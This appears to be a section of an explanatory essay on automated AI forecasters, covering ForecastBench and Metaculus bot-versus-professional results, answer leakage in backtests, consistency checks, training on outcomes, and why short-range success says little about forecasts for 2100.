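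There is good reason to be careful with the July result, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems that answered different questions. That adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares current systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

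The other reason is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than if they had repeated the price. None did reliably better, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their scores may therefore be similar partly because both stayed near a good price.

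Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running contests against live human opponents. A team of the ten best automated forecasters, or "bots", competes with a team of ten professionals whom Metaculus chose for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the bots' average score per question in each contest, where zero would mean a tie.

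| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference between the two teams in the summer is far too small to show that either was better. The top four individual forecasters were still all professionals. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027. If anything, that projection now looks cautious.

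A bot also won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth. Some developers bet on their systems' forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that one of them turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Leaked answers can't explain winning bets, because nobody knows the outcome when the trader places the bet, but a few of the many thousands of traders will get rich by luck.

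All these results come from short-range forecasts. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, and questions in the Metaculus Cup had to resolve within the season. When Alur and colleagues tested their system on live markets in August 2025, they scored the 64 markets that closed within 11 days. So the best AI systems now have roughly the record that superforecasters had after the Good Judgment Project, which was excellent over months but did not extend to decades.

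Automated forecasters also seem to share superforecasters' weakness on AI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and automated forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Alexander counts as a miss. Some of the experts he spoke to think the underestimates could be one large piece of bad luck, since progress on one AI question tends to come with progress on the others. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI.

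Researchers could in principle use a fixed method to measure how accuracy declines with the horizon, because software doesn't age or change its habits as a person does. But keeping it running would be difficult. When Daniel Paleka and others wanted to test a leading system from earlier in 2024, they couldn't reproduce it, because the news service it searched had already closed the access it relied on. A system frozen today would need its search tools, and perhaps its supplier, to remain available until 2051. Even then, its owners would have to wait for the outcomes, unless they could test it on past events.

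### How tests on past events leak the answers

In a backtest, researchers choose a past date, give the system only what was known then, and ask it to predict what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcomes can still reach the system.

A model tested on past events may have read about the outcomes in its training text. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's training text, but only as a rough guide for users. Researchers told a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 that its cut-off was a month later, and it then gave the correct date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It might have guessed the date, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Alur and colleagues give two different cut-off dates for the model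 they used, October 2023 and May 2024, though both fall before their questions begin.

Search engines also leak later information, even when researchers restrict them to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, a connection that few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Websites also update old pages. Alur and colleagues asked for information about the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, and one result included its share price in July 2025.

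When a test uses past questions, the inclusion of a question can reveal its answer. Suppose a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees it in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the organisers must already know the result. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way because they resolved early.

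Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are worse. One such question was whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened. On one set of these questions, even very simple programs could answer more than 80% correctly.

How much leakage matters depends on the system. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and removing every suspicious result barely changed their Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, their automatic detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample. A different language model appeared to beat all the others on their harder questions, with a score of 0.1076, until they found that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, which made the score invalid.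 According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review written while superforecasters still led ForecastBench, no claim of parity had yet ruled out leaks and luck, though Alur and colleagues had done the best job of it.

Even a test without leaks can reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election, which either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything will score 0.25. One who answers as if one party is certain to win has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but if dozens of systems compete and a few gamble, a gambler will probably finish first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system over several separate periods.

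Backtests of long-range forecasts would suffer more from all these problems. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2001 was trained on text about the following 25 years, and filtering its searches can't remove what it learned. Long-range outcomes also depend heavily on a few large developments, such as how fast AI advances, so a lucky assumption about one of them could determine which forecaster scores best.

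### Finding errors without outcomes

Some forecasting errors are visible before anything resolves. If a system gives an event a 50% chance and gives its opposite 60%, something is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured such contradictions by imagining a trader who bets against the system on both questions. If the system gives the event a probability of a and its opposite b, she can guarantee herself a profit of

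−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

whatever happens. The profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers treated as a failed check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten points, it is about 0.057, because a ten-point error matters more when a probability is close to zero.

The study tested eight language models, with different instructions, on ten kinds of consistency check. It compared how much each forecaster contradicted itself with its Brier score once the questions had resolved. A correlation near 1 in the table means the forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

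| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions from news reports |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional forecasts average out to the present one | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The second check did very well. But language models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so a model's score on a general exam also partly predicts how well it forecasts. Errors on MMLU, the exam benchmark from Steinhardt's contest, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the same two sets of questions. The ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than MMLU errors alone.

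When the researchers adjusted a system's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for but no more accurate overall. That makes sense, because a system can pass several of the checks without forecasting well, for example by answering 50% to every question.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and someone could write the same kind for 2100. They would catch careless mistakes, like those of the XPT participants who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050. But a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction through AI at 0.38% and one who puts it at 3% could both pass every check, so we can't use them to decide which forecaster to believe.

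### Models that have read only old text

People can practise on past events too. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) mentions an app for this, but calls it an imperfect shortcut. Someone who lived through the 1990s can't forecast them fairly, but in principle a language model trained only on text from before 1990 could. Researchers could grade its 25-year forecasts the same day it made them.

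Testing long-term forecasts with an AI system whose knowledge of modern events has been removed would come closer than anything else to solving the feedback problem, but it is still a proposal. Scott Alexander calls it "the dream experimental setup" in Astral Codex Ten. The one encouraging result he finds in existing research comes from Tetlock's 25-year study, which tested people, not AI systems.

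Every language model has, in a weaker sense, read only old text, because its training text ends at some date. In a live test by Alur and colleagues, a system with search turned off forecast events in August 2025 from text that ended 15 to 22 months earlier. It scored 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything. With search, it scored 0.10. The formula that pushes the system's forecasts away from 50% may have made the failure worse. The result is limited evidence about forecasts over decades, since there were only 64 questions and traders were betting on recent news that the model had no way of knowing. But it suggests that a model without recent news can be badly overconfident about what has changed since its training text ended.

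A serious attempt with older text would face several difficulties:

- Much less text survives from before 1950 than a modern language model learns from, so the model would probably reason worse than the systems whose long-range skill we want to measure.
- Old text can contain later information, such as an editor's introduction to a reprinted book. A wrongly dated page would leak in the same way as an updated website.
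- People who know what happened would write the questions. They would be more likely to ask about the Soviet Union's survival than about that of some country which stayed dull.
- The years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate periods of 25 years. A thousand questions about one of them might all depend on the same war.

The questions are probably the easiest of these to fix. Researchers could use questions that people asked at the time, including the 61 that Tetlock put to his forecasters in 1997, and compare the model's answers with the forecasters'.

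If such a model worked, researchers could build many automated forecasters with the same cut-off date, score each on the following year and on the following 25 years, and see whether those that did best over one year also did best over 25. This would directly test whether skill transfers across horizons, which no study of people has managed to do. But the result might not hold for human superforecasters.

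### Training on outcomes

Developers could also train a language model to forecast by rewarding it when it gives a high probability to something that happens. Most of the best systems have not relied on this. A single outcome depends partly on luck, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this noise among the main obstacles to training. It suggests also training on past events that models remember poorly.

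The larger difficulty for long-range forecasting is that the training questions have short horizons. If a model's text ends in mid-2024 and its developers train it on outcomes at the end of 2026, no question can have a horizon of more than two and a half years, and most will be much shorter. Training on older questions would bring back the problem of leaks, because the model's text may already contain the answers.

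The order of the training questions also causes problems. If a model is trained on the result of an election and then gets a question about the earlier primaries, it already has a strong hint. Developers can avoid this by training on events in chronological order. But then the training data always includes what happened just before each event, so, as Paleka and colleagues point out, the model learns to forecast only over short horizons. As with superforecasters, a tendency to predict little change could improve the model's score in training and still lead to bad forecasts about 2060.

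### Grading futurists by machine

Language models could also help grade the futurists' old predictions, which have already come due but take a lot of work to assess. Spicer had a language model find and grade the technology predictions in an article by Asimov, using Arb's rubric. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified, and its grades matched Arb's on seven of those ten. Spicer reports this rate more cautiously as over 60%.

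A rate of 60% or 70% is better than it sounds, because there are three possible grades. A grader that assigned grades to Asimov's technology predictions at random, in the same proportions as Arb, would match Arb about 38% of the time. But with only ten predictions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 40% and 89%. Spicer also reports only one run, and he had adjusted the instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's after finding that the model was generally harsher. The number of predictions an earlier model found in the same article ranged from 6 to 17.

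Agreement at this level is good enough for a first pass. A machine could read hundreds of books, list the predictions, and pass the doubtful ones to people. It could also compare futurists with one another if it graded them all equally strictly. It couldn't show that a futurist with a 47% hit rate was better than one with 44%, and its hit rates wouldn't be comparable with Arb's. It would save only a modest amount of time, because collecting the texts took five of the eight weeks of Arb's project, and Spicer didn't automate that.

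He also left out the difficulty ratings, which matter most for judging skill. A current language model has the same hindsight as a human grader, but one trained only on text from before 1964 could estimate how likely Asimov's prediction of telephones with screens looked at the time. If someone can build such a model and show that its probabilities are accurate, it would supply the baseline that studies of futurists have always lacked.

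### Asking a machine about 2100

Researchers have demonstrated the first of the four claims for automation, and the third for inputs such as news and prices. Nobody has yet shown that a fixed method stays accurate when forecasting decades ahead, or that a model trained on old text can forecast that far. The machines' recent success against professionals is therefore a reason to use them for questions about next month, but it adds little to what we know about anyone's forecasts for 2100.

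Today's systems could still give a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 within minutes of being asked, but that number might not be independent of human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system can match human forecasters by finding and copying their forecasts, and the XPT's results have been public for years. If a system gave 0.4%, the superforecasters' median, we couldn't easily tell whether it had found new reasons for that figure or copied it.

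The final correction, multiplying log-odds by √3, would matter even more. On ForecastBench, it improved scores by a few thousandths of a point for events a few weeks or months ahead. Applied to extinction risk, it would cut the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.24%, a factor of 12, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.0065%, a factor of nearly 60. No outcome before 2100 could show whether these cuts were justified.
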